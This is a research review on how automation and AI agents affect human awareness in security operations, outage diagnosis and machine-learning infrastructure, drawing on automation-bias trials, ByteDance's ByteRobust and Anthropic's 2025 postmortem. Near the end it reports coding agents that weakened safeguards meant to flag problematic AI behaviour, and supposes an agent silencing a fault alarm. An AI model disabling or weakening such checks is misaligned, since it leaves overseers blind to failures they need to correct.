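Even a perfect measure of awareness would not show whether awareness improves outcomes. Security researchers have mostly assumed that it does and have seldom tested this. If analysts with better awareness stop more attacks, the reason may be that experienced people are better at both. To separate the effect of awareness from that of experience, a researcher could randomly assign analysts to different displays, test their awareness before the intruder's decisive move, and then count how many stop the intruder. If a display improved awareness scores but analysts stopped no more intrusions, something else would be holding them back, such as slow approvals or a lack of authority to disconnect machines.

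Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those run so far. If the correlation between awareness and performance in security is about 0.26, the average elsewhere, a researcher needs about 114 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Moosmann's study had 12 analysts, and CyberCog's pilot had three volunteers.

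## What happens to human awareness when AI does the triage and diagnosis?

Some of the largest experiments on security analysts now come from a company that sells AI assistants. They measure analysts' speed and accuracy, but not what analysts understand while an assistant does part of the job. Human-factors researchers have studied how automation affects people's understanding since the 1980s, in factories, power plants and aircraft. Their main concern is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only monitor automation are slower to notice when it fails and less able to take over.

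### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account. It describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of a plant as possible. The operators still have to do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automation, which the company installed because it does the job better than they can.

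Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators keep a log so that they look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot used the rudder to make up for a failing engine. The pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the ocean. Similarly, software that keeps restarting a crashing server can hide a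 growing fault from an SRE.

Taking over is hard because an operator's picture of the plant consists mostly of predictions and decisions she has already made, which take time to build up. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an engineer paged at 3 a.m. has no time to prepare this way.

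Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge was concerned that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire the same skills. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Endsley similarly argues in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about its state and the less likely they are to be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum.

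### What the experiments found

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from passively receiving answers instead of working them out.

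In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether people's results rose or fell as automation increased. A score of 1 means the result always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

| Result | Experiments | Average score |
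|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped when it worked but hurt when it failed. Its effect on awareness was less consistent than the average suggests. As automation increased, awareness fell in five experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's (−0.84), rose in two, and showed no relation in four. Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so their figure partly reflects people's actions rather than their awareness.

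They divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation seemed to do the most harm when it went beyond analysis and began choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared automation that stopped at or before analysis with automation that went further, the score for performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six appear to have measured it, so the idea is promising but has little data to support it.

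An analyst who has to decide whether to disconnect a payroll computer must find out what it does, who is using it and how far the intruder has got. If a program recommends disconnecting it and offers a button, she can agree without knowing any of this. People also tend to remember what they work out themselves better than what they are told. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found that pilots in a flight experiment responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target but left them the decision to fire than when it did everything.

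Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because people had more attention left for the screen. But they recovered less well from a failure if the computer had also been carrying out the actions. Kaber and Endsley, describing what seems to be the same experiment, say the task was to eliminate colored boxes before they reached the center of a screen. That is very different from investigating a break-in, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with a complex system.

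Gathering information is also harder to separate from making decisions in an investigation than in a cockpit, because each finding shapes the next search. When an AI agent, a program that plans its own steps and uses tools, gathers evidence for an analyst, it chooses what to search for next. Even if the analyst still reaches the verdict, the agent may therefore take over some of the work that would have helped her understand the case.

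### What do analysts ask an assistant?

*Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI for SOCs published between 2017 and 2023. Of these, 65 percent dealt with detection, and 88 percent used methods that did not explain their results. Unlike those methods, a large language model can answer an analyst's questions and give explanations in ordinary language, though the explanations may be wrong.

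The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of what analysts asked GPT-4 in a working SOC. Forty-five analysts sent 3,090 queries in ten months, or about seven each per month. They asked what commands meant in 31 percent of the queries, the largest group, and asked for help writing or editing text in another 22 percent.

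This is encouraging, because an analyst who asks what a command does is trying to understand the evidence. But the study counted questions in one organization. It did not measure analysts' speed or accuracy, or test whether they understood the answers or could read a similar command without help the following week.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarizing threat information, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. As practitioners delegated more, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they relied too much on the model. They still expected to adopt the technology because competitors were doing so.

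These are opinions rather than measurements, and some are already dated because the models improved a great deal while the interviews were under way, from January 2025 to April 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if Endsley is right about the automation conundrum, people will also be less ready for the mistakes that remain.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed field study so far. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months and built an AI companion based on what they learned there. When an analyst gives it an alert, the companion searches the logs, looks up internet addresses, finds out who owns the computer and drafts a report. It can't change anything in the SOC's systems, and the analyst makes the final decision.

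Other experienced analysts could use the companion during the last four months, and six of them used it on 108 alerts. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed. The analysts used at least part of the companion's text in 91 percent of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in 67 percent and kept its recommendation in 69 percent.

The analysts clearly did not copy everything. Of the 40 alerts that the companion labeled uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those were the same alert about a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious but that students at the university often set up. The analysts knew this, and none of the companion's tools could have provided that information. Here automation seems to have worked as its supporters hope, by doing the searches and leaving the analysts free to apply what they knew.

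However, nearly all the corrections went in one direction. Analysts removed a recommended action from 34 reports and never added one. The published counts also imply that they closed as harmless all 38 alerts that the companion had labeled harmless. All 38 may have been harmless, but an analyst who relied too much on the companion would miss an attack that it labeled harmless. Nobody independently rechecked the alerts, so the study can't show whether analysts missed any attacks this way.

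The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The study didn't test the analysts' awareness. The researchers had built the tool they were evaluating, and the analysts chose which alerts to use it on.

All the analysts had worked in the SOC for at least six months, and managers had picked them partly because they were more likely to spot the companion's mistakes. They had presumably learned about the tunnels by investigating alerts themselves. A student who starts with the companion might never learn what is normal on that network, which is Bainbridge's concern about the next generation, or she might learn it faster by reading many finished investigations. Following new analysts for a year would show which happens.

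### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead an analyst to act on a false alarm, or to ignore an attack because the software labeled it harmless. The second mistake is usually worse, since nobody may look at the case again.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best evidence that this happens in security work. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent he tested. He had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. A second saw its verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in that order but didn't know an AI was involved.

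The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original set correctly, so Bono created mistakes by changing some of its verdicts. Each analyst's queue included one harmless email that the agent appeared to have labeled malicious and one malicious email that it appeared to have labeled harmless. He attached to the malicious email an explanation taken from a similar email that was harmless.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct without the agent | Correct with the agent |
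|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted mistake) | 83% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those working alone. The order of the queue may explain part of the difference. Analysts with the agent reached this email after the five at the front, most of which were malicious, while those working alone saw the emails in random order. Comparing the analysts who had the agent with the group that saw the same order without verdicts would separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the order.

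Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts. Analysts with the agent spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than those without it, and the difference in the third row of the table is not statistically significant. However, each analyst saw only one mistake of that kind, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

He also argues that analysts need not read the emails the agent clears, because they usually agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already works this way. But by his own figures, analysts would catch fewer malicious emails. If the agent flags 80 percent of malicious emails, and analysts read only what it flags and recognize 88 percent of the malicious ones, they will catch about 70 percent of all malicious emails. If they also read the rest and catch 54 percent of the agent's misses, the total rises to about 81 percent,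 but they have to read 25 emails instead of five. A company might reasonably decide that the extra 11 points aren't worth the time, but the benefit isn't negligible.

In the trial's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and nobody reads the emails it clears. It falls to 3.1 when the agent makes more mistakes and the queue contains more malicious emails. In both cases, 83 percent of the gain comes from not reading the emails the agent clears.

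The trial measured speed and accuracy, but not what the analysts understood about the attacks. Over time, analysts who see only flagged emails may lose their sense of what an ordinary reported email looks like, which they would need to recognize an unusual one.

An earlier Microsoft trial tested Security Copilot, an assistant for analysts, on 149 novices. According to the 2026 survey, those who used it were 26 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate. Microsoft was again evaluating its own product, and the trial was not blinded. The task was short, so the trial doesn't show what the novices would have learned from months of the same work, with or without the assistant.

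Researchers also test agents with no analyst involved. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five ways of organizing an agent's reasoning. Each agent starts with one alert and must search a working SIEM for evidence before deciding whether to close or escalate the alert. This is closer to an analyst's job than an older test, SIABench, which gives the agent the alert and a selected recording of network traffic. Both tests measure the agent's reliability, but a SOC would also want to know whether its analysts can tell which of the agent's verdicts are wrong.

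### AI and outage diagnosis

Engineers also use language models to diagnose outages, but it is harder to build a test from an outage than from a set of emails. In 2025 ClickHouse, which sells a database that many companies use to store telemetry, gave five leading models real telemetry and checked whether they could find the causes of incidents. According to InfoQ's *Site Reliability Engineering* page, ClickHouse concluded that the models couldn't yet replace site reliability engineers. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result is a poor guide to what an agent can do now. ClickHouse also didn't test the awareness of engineers who work with the models.

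Meta has built a system that uses simple rules to pick out possible causes of a problem and a language model to rank them. The engineer still chooses among the causes, which should keep her more involved than a single answer would. Meta's investigation tools also help engineers debug machine-learning workflows, according to InfoQ.

But a ranked list may narrow an engineer's search. Rules that look for recent software releases would have missed the closed shop that led to Etsy's outage, and an engineer with a convincing list of five software changes might take longer to consider other causes. However, an agent can search far more records than a person can, and might have pointed Cloudflare's responders to the permissions change.

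The timing of the list probably matters. An engineer who sees it before forming her own explanation may never think of one that isn't on it, whereas an engineer who has already written down her leading explanation can use the list to add to it or challenge it. Teams could test this by replaying old outages for engineers who don't know the cause, giving half of them the list at the start and the other half after ten minutes.

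Engineers learn about an outage by trying repairs, and an agent that makes the repairs itself takes over those experiments. If it has tried six repairs before it calls for help, the engineer has to reconstruct what each one did, and some of the symptoms she sees may come from the repairs. By then, the easy remedies have already failed. The operators Bainbridge described needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a process even when it was running normally.

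### Do evidence, confidence and summaries help?

Designers usually try to keep people informed by showing them why the software reached its conclusion. In the university SOC, such explanations strongly affected whether analysts used the companion. At first, the companion reported its findings as text. Analysts would not rely on these reports, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. They used the companion on only three alerts in the first four weeks.

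The researchers then had the companion take a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts used it on 105 more alerts and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90 percent of the resulting reports. The screenshots helped because they came straight from the service, whereas a language model can invent a search result.

This shows that analysts found the evidence easier to accept, but not that they became better at catching mistakes. The companion outright disagreed with analysts seven times, and only one of those cases was a clear error by the companion. In that case, the alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The companion looked up the malware and wrote about it as though it were on the computer, although it had found no sign of it there. A screenshot of the malware's record would have been real, but it would not have shown that the malware was on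 the computer. The analyst closed the alert as harmless, probably because they noticed that nothing connected the malware to the computer.

Written explanations can mislead people as well. The analysts in Bono's trial could read the agent's reasons, but they still missed nearly half of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared. Bainbridge argued that people can check a computer's decisions only if they can follow its methods and keep up with its speed. The companion partly meets this condition by keeping a record of every search and its result. But checking adds work, and Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

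Stating the software's confidence had limited success in the same two studies. Bono told analysts that when the agent judged an alert harmless, it was correct about 95 percent of the time. In a queue with 20 such verdicts, this implies about one mistake, and he had planted exactly one. The analysts knew roughly how many mistakes to expect but had no indication of which verdicts were wrong.

Confidence in a particular verdict is more useful. When the university's companion labeled an alert uncertain, analysts often used their knowledge of the network to resolve it. However, they deleted the companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them. This makes sense if they had resolved the uncertainty, but a colleague who reads the report later can't tell whether they did. A short note such as "students often set up these tunnels" would make this clear, and a new analyst could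 learn from it.

Summaries are meant to help people catch up when they start a shift or join an incident late. Banstola and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts wrote them with the model, they could save effort and produce more readable, consistent summaries. In Microsoft's trial with novices, the largest reported gain, 46 percent, was in summarizing incidents.

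These results concern the text and the effort of writing it, but a handover succeeds only if the reader understands the incident correctly. A fluent summary with one important omission could leave her more confident and less well informed than a messy chat log would. The simplest way to check is to ask her a few questions after she reads the summary, such as which systems are affected, what the team has tried and what it still doesn't know. The person handing over can correct any mistakes on the spot.

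### When attacks move faster than people

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI was helping attackers work faster, which makes it harder to insist that a person approve every step. At the US supercomputing center, one intruder was scanning other machines from a captured server two minutes after breaking in, and even someone already on duty could hardly have understood the situation that quickly.

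Bainbridge's advice on the same problem in chemical plants and reactors depends on how quickly a failure develops and how much it costs to shut the system down. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can respond manually. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs to develop.

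In a SOC, this suggests letting software disconnect an ordinary laptop at once, since an analyst can reconnect it a few minutes later if the alarm was false. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records could do more harm than the attack, so the software might instead block one account or connection to gain time while an analyst investigates. In both cases, it should immediately tell the analyst what it did and why, or she may mistake its actions for the attacker's.

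Faster attacks also increase the pressure to let software close alerts, because a long queue gives an intruder more time. Closing alerts automatically is riskier than automatic containment because the SOC may not find out about a wrongly closed alert for months, while the owner of a wrongly disconnected laptop complains within minutes.

Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. A SOC could similarly have analysts investigate a random sample of alerts, including some that the agent would have closed, before they see its verdict. Analysts would stay in practice and keep learning what is normal on their network. Adding planted attacks to the sample would also show whether the agent and the analysts miss the same ones.

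## What fails in machine-learning infrastructure, and who notices?

Machine-learning (ML) infrastructure consists of the clusters, schedulers, training jobs and serving systems that companies use to build and run AI models. Like security analysts and SREs, the engineers who supervise these large automated systems see them only through telemetry. Some failures stop thousands of machines at once, and software detects them within seconds. Weeks may pass before anyone notices a failure that makes the model slightly worse but leaves every machine running.

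### How a training cluster works

A language model is a huge set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts text well, and accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do the arithmetic. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe a run in which 1,200 machines with eight GPUs each trained one model for three months. A step works roughly like this:

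1. Each group of machines takes a different batch of text and predicts it. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are.
2. The machines calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss.
3. They combine their gradients and update the weights, so that every group starts the next step with the same model.

The third step makes the machines wait for each other. If one crashes, the whole run stops, and if one is slow, it delays all the others.

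A scheduler assigns machines to jobs, and health checks test the machines before and during a run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and anything else the job needs to resume. If a job saves one every 30 minutes, a crash loses 15 minutes of work on average. Restarting a job on 10,000 GPUs can take another ten minutes or more.

These delays add up because large runs stop so often. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, whose training on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted about every 2.78 hours over 54 days. A run interrupted that often would lose about 15 percent of its time with half-hourly checkpoints and ten-minute restarts. Yet even if machines with eight GPUs each had caused every interruption, the average machine would have caused one only about every 237 days.

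ByteDance's management system, ByteRobust, cut the loss to as little as 3 percent on the 9,600-GPU run. It can save a checkpoint at every step, with copies on other machines, and keeps a few tested machines on standby. Reinforcement learning is harder to protect because some GPUs generate answers while others update the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that handles each role separately. The system kept one such job productive 80 percent of the time, which the paper reports as 20 percent higher than with ByteRobust.

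### Crashes and hangs

Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months, across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes.

| Symptom | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a GPU program | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Overloaded processor or not enough main memory | 11,662 | 21.1% |
| Other explicit errors, such as a full disk or a network fault | 8,057 | 14.6% |
| Job hangs | 5,506 | 9.9% |
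| Job slows down | 442 | 0.8% |
| Invalid numbers in the calculation | 148 | 0.3% |
| Engineers restart the job to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

A crashed GPU usually produces an error message and stops the run, so somebody will notice. The main harm from a delay in noticing is idle machines. ByteRobust detects a missing GPU in ten seconds, whereas a standard timeout takes about ten minutes. In ten minutes, 9,600 idle GPUs waste 1,600 GPU-hours.

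An error message often leaves the cause of a failure uncertain. In one month, 62 incidents in ByteDance's large jobs involved an "illegal memory access". The infrastructure caused 21 of them, and the engineers' own code caused 41. An engineer who wrongly blames the hardware will replace working machines, and the job will crash again on the new ones.

When a job hangs, its programs keep running but make no progress and stop writing to the logs. The cause may be a network switch, a faulty GPU or a configuration mistake. Engineers who rely on a timeout may wait 30 or 60 minutes to learn that anything is wrong. ByteRobust looks for other signs, such as ten minutes without network traffic between machines. It then compares what every program is doing at that moment, treats the majority as healthy and removes the group of machines that the outliers share.

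Often only one or two of the eight machines in such a group are faulty. ByteDance gives up the six or seven good ones as well because finding the faulty ones would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines and restarted the run, and several days of testing then showed that two had defective GPU cores. Like the Etsy engineers who switched off the sidebar, ByteRobust limits the damage before anyone understands the fault. Someone still has to investigate afterwards, or the faulty machines may be assigned to another job.

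### One slow machine

A slow machine gives a much weaker signal. It lowers the share of the GPUs' theoretical computing capacity that the training uses, which engineers track. But all the machines wait for the slowest one, so their network traffic and computing activity fall together, and every machine looks slow.

A slowdown may occur because an overheating GPU has reduced its own speed or because a new version of the code is less efficient. In one case at ByteDance, engineers had locked the GPUs' clock frequency, and a diagnostic program removed the lock while testing them, so the GPUs ran slower afterwards. Anyone who investigated by running more diagnostics would have been using the same program.

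ByteRobust compares the programs' activity every ten seconds, five times in a row, and removes the group that most often stands out. If nobody finds the slow machine, the run still finishes, but later. For example, if one machine out of 1,200 takes 20 percent longer on each step, the others wait for it, and a 90-day run takes 108 days.

### A sudden rise in the loss

During a normal run, the loss falls gradually, with small fluctuations. ByteRobust raises an alarm if the loss or the size of the gradient grows fivefold, or if either becomes NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero.

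A rise in training loss can mean that the model has reached a batch of bad data, that a setting makes the weights change too fast, that new code contains a bug, or that a GPU is calculating wrongly. Depending on the cause, an engineer might skip the batch, change the setting, go back to the old code or remove a machine. Infrastructure caused three of the four NaN incidents in a month of ByteDance's large jobs, and user code caused the other.

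ByteRobust investigates possible causes in a fixed order. It tests the GPUs and the network, then has every machine run one training step of a small reference model on the same input and checks that the results match exactly. If they do, it restarts the job, and if the problem returns, it removes recent code changes. Resolving a NaN incident took 71 minutes on average, compared with about a minute and a half for a crash caused by an error in a GPU program.

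A small spike may disappear without lasting harm. A NaN is more serious, because almost any calculation that includes one produces another. Once it gets into the weights, it can spread through the whole model, and the GPUs then do useless work until somebody restores a checkpoint. Any checkpoints saved in the meantime are useless too.

### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a GPU returns a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It can cause a spike or a NaN, but often it produces no visible signal.

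*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for such corruption. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and gave both the same calculations, so any difference had to come from corruption. In the first experiment, twelve of the fifteen produced errors. On the worst machine, about 3 percent of the values in one kind of calculation were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in 100 million were. The errors tended to come in bursts, so a short test could easily miss them.

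The error in the gradient at each training step was small, never more than about 5 percent of the gradient's size. The loss during initial training stayed close to that of the healthy machine, so an engineer watching the loss curve would have seen nothing wrong, even though the weights were drifting away from the correct ones.

A model trained on a faulty machine differs from one trained on a healthy machine, but it isn't necessarily worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained existing ones further), most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. On a few machines the loss spiked, and in some cases the corruption ruined the weights completely. An undetected fault is therefore usually harmless but occasionally ruins the model, and the loss curve may not show which has happened until late in the run. In a large cluster, one machine's bad gradient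 also enters the update that all the others use, so the error spreads and its origin gets harder to trace.

Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. These counts include only detected corruption. At ByteDance, a standard NVIDIA diagnostic tool catches about 70 percent of cases.

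For the hardest cases, ByteRobust replays the job on small groups of machines. Suppose it has 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. It forms six groups of four neighbors and replays the job on each. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 goes wrong.
2. It then groups the machines by the remainder after dividing their number by six. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong.
3. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups, so ByteRobust removes it.

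The method assumes that a single machine is faulty and that the fault reappears in both rounds of replay. If the fault appears in only 70 percent of replays, the method finds the machine about half the time. ByteDance needed the method for only 1.23 percent of failures across 19 runs on at least 9,600 GPUs.

Newer methods try to catch the corruption as it happens. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flag suspicious updates to the weights and recompute the latest step. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that faults do lasting harm mainly when they hit the calculations of how relevant parts of a text are to each other. Their method protects those calculations most heavily and slows training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent, which on a 9,600-GPU cluster equals the work of about 160 to 650 GPUs. Both groups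 tested models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, whereas ByteDance's two production models had more than 70 billion and 200 billion. Xia and colleagues also inserted the faults artificially, and Ma and colleagues warn that such faults may differ from real ones.

### When a served model gets worse

After training a model, a company runs copies of it on many servers. A router sends each request to one server, which calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next, picks one and repeats until the answer is complete. The usual metrics show how many requests arrive, how fast the servers answer and how many return errors. These metrics all count a wrong answer as a success if it arrives on time.

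Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind that overlapped at the company in August and early September 2025. Anthropic was serving its Claude models on three kinds of chips, through Amazon and Google as well as its own interface.

| Fault | What users could see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long texts. | Worse answers | August 5 to September 4, rising from August 29 |
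| A configuration error corrupted some output. | Odd characters or broken code | Until September 2 |
| A bug in the compiler for Google's chips made servers choose worse tokens. | Worse answers | August 26 to September 5, and until September 12 for Opus 3 |

The dates come from status notices that Willison (2025) quoted and from the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*. The routing fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

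Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was "sticky", so a session sent to the wrong servers tended to return there. This probably made the complaints harder to interpret. If the router had chosen a server afresh each time, a user who sent ten requests in that hour would have had an 83 percent chance of getting at least one affected answer. With sticky routing, a few users got repeated affected answers while most got none. Someone comparing users' reports could reasonably have concluded that those few were imagining things. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble at first looked like normal variation.

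Anthropic evaluates its models with standard sets of questions, but these tests did not pick up the decline. The company attributed this partly to Claude's often recovering well from isolated mistakes. Chance variation in the scores may also have hidden it. If a test has 500 questions and the model normally gets 80 percent right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. A fault that affects 16 percent of requests, and lowers accuracy on those by ten points, reduces the overall score by only 1.6 points. If it affects 1 percent of requests, the drop is 0.1 points, and the test would need about 160,000 questions to reduce chance variation to the same size. Testing each type of server separately would reveal such a fault much sooner, because the affected servers' low scores would not be averaged with the others.

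The overlap between the faults delayed diagnosis further. They had different symptoms and affected different models and chips, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Fixing one fault also left the others in place, so an engineer who corrected the configuration on September 2 and saw users still complaining could easily have thought the correction had failed.

The question "What changed?" also had a misleading answer. Complaints rose on August 29 after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers. That change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but the routing fault was already more than three weeks old. Undoing the change would have reduced the complaints without fixing the fault.

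Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic understood it, and the company admitted that its staff had overlooked it for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Meanwhile, customers may have relied on bad answers or put broken code into their own products, and repairing the servers did not correct those errors. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on September 17, a day before the routing fix was complete on Amazon's service.

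A similar decline in 2026 came from changes to the product, so a search for faulty hardware would not have found the cause. The blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) traces a month of complaints about Anthropic's coding product to three changes: a new default setting, a caching bug, and one line in the model's standing instructions that lowered a test score by 3 percent.

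### Who watches now?

Software already handles most routine failures in training. During the three-month run at ByteDance, ByteRobust removed machines and restarted the job after 128 explicit failures, more than one a day. Wan and colleagues measured how fast the system detected and repaired faults. They did not test what the engineers understood, so any conclusion about human awareness in these clusters must be inferred from other fields.

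AI agents are taking over part of the remaining work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them from August 1 to October 18. The success rate was 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

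According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success meant completing the task without human intervention. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier assessed whether each task had succeeded, and the company counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. OpenAI updated its method for at least some of the November figures, so these details may have changed.

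The 79 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of faults that agents detect. If five of 100 training runs have a fault, an agent that misses all five and raises 16 false alarms still succeeds at 79 percent of its tasks, because it correctly reports that the other 79 runs are fine. If OpenAI still leaves out uncertain cases, the figure is also least informative about silent corruption, where engineers may never learn what happened. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so they probably give agents the kinds of monitoring that agents do well. Comparing 79 with 25 percent has the same weakness, because the two kinds of task may differ in difficulty. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the agents' improvement over the year.

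According to the September report, OpenAI's researchers were also using agents more to monitor runs and get technical help. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This probably saves everyone time, but teams also learn about cluster faults when several researchers report the same problem within a week. If agents work around a fault instead, the team may never find out about it.

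An agent can also interfere with monitoring. EconoTimes mentions an October incident in which two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent with permission to repair a cluster could likewise turn off a training-fault alarm that keeps stopping its job, although the safeguards in the October incident were not alarms of that kind. The engineer would then see no warnings on her dashboard, as she would during a healthy run.

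People still make some of the final decisions. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer was out of the loop because she had not done the diagnosis or repair herself. Even if the repair passed every test Claude ran, she needs to know what those tests would have missed.

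## What can teams that oversee machine-learning infrastructure take from this research?

An engineer approving an agent's repair needs to know what the agent did, why the pipeline broke and what the repair might break. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how well the people who run ML infrastructure know these things. Their teams can therefore only infer lessons from research on security analysts and SREs, and those lessons are less reliable the more the work differs.

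Several studies come close to testing what engineers know during an incident. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 37 practitioners in six organizations described the information they use to monitor their models, but nobody tested them during an incident. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), eight on-call engineers had an AI agent for eight weeks, but the study was about their runbooks, the written instructions for handling incidents. *DrP* (2025) counted the steps an engineer at Meta takes to investigate a problem. Automation cut them by a factor of 4 to 20, leaving the engineer only the result to read. That makes on-call shifts easier, but engineers may learn less about the fault, and a count of steps can't show whether they do.

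*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources. Of the 78 that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, and only two of the 94 reported a user study. Secrecy may partly explain this, since *Complex activities in an operations center* (2013), a case study of a commercial data center, reported that few such studies existed because the work is so sensitive.

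### Displays and change records

A goal-directed task analysis works if experienced people can describe their goals and decisions. Engineers who run training clusters probably can, because they get plenty of experience with failures and mostly agree that the goal is to keep the job making useful progress. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a Microsoft report of a failure every 45 minutes.

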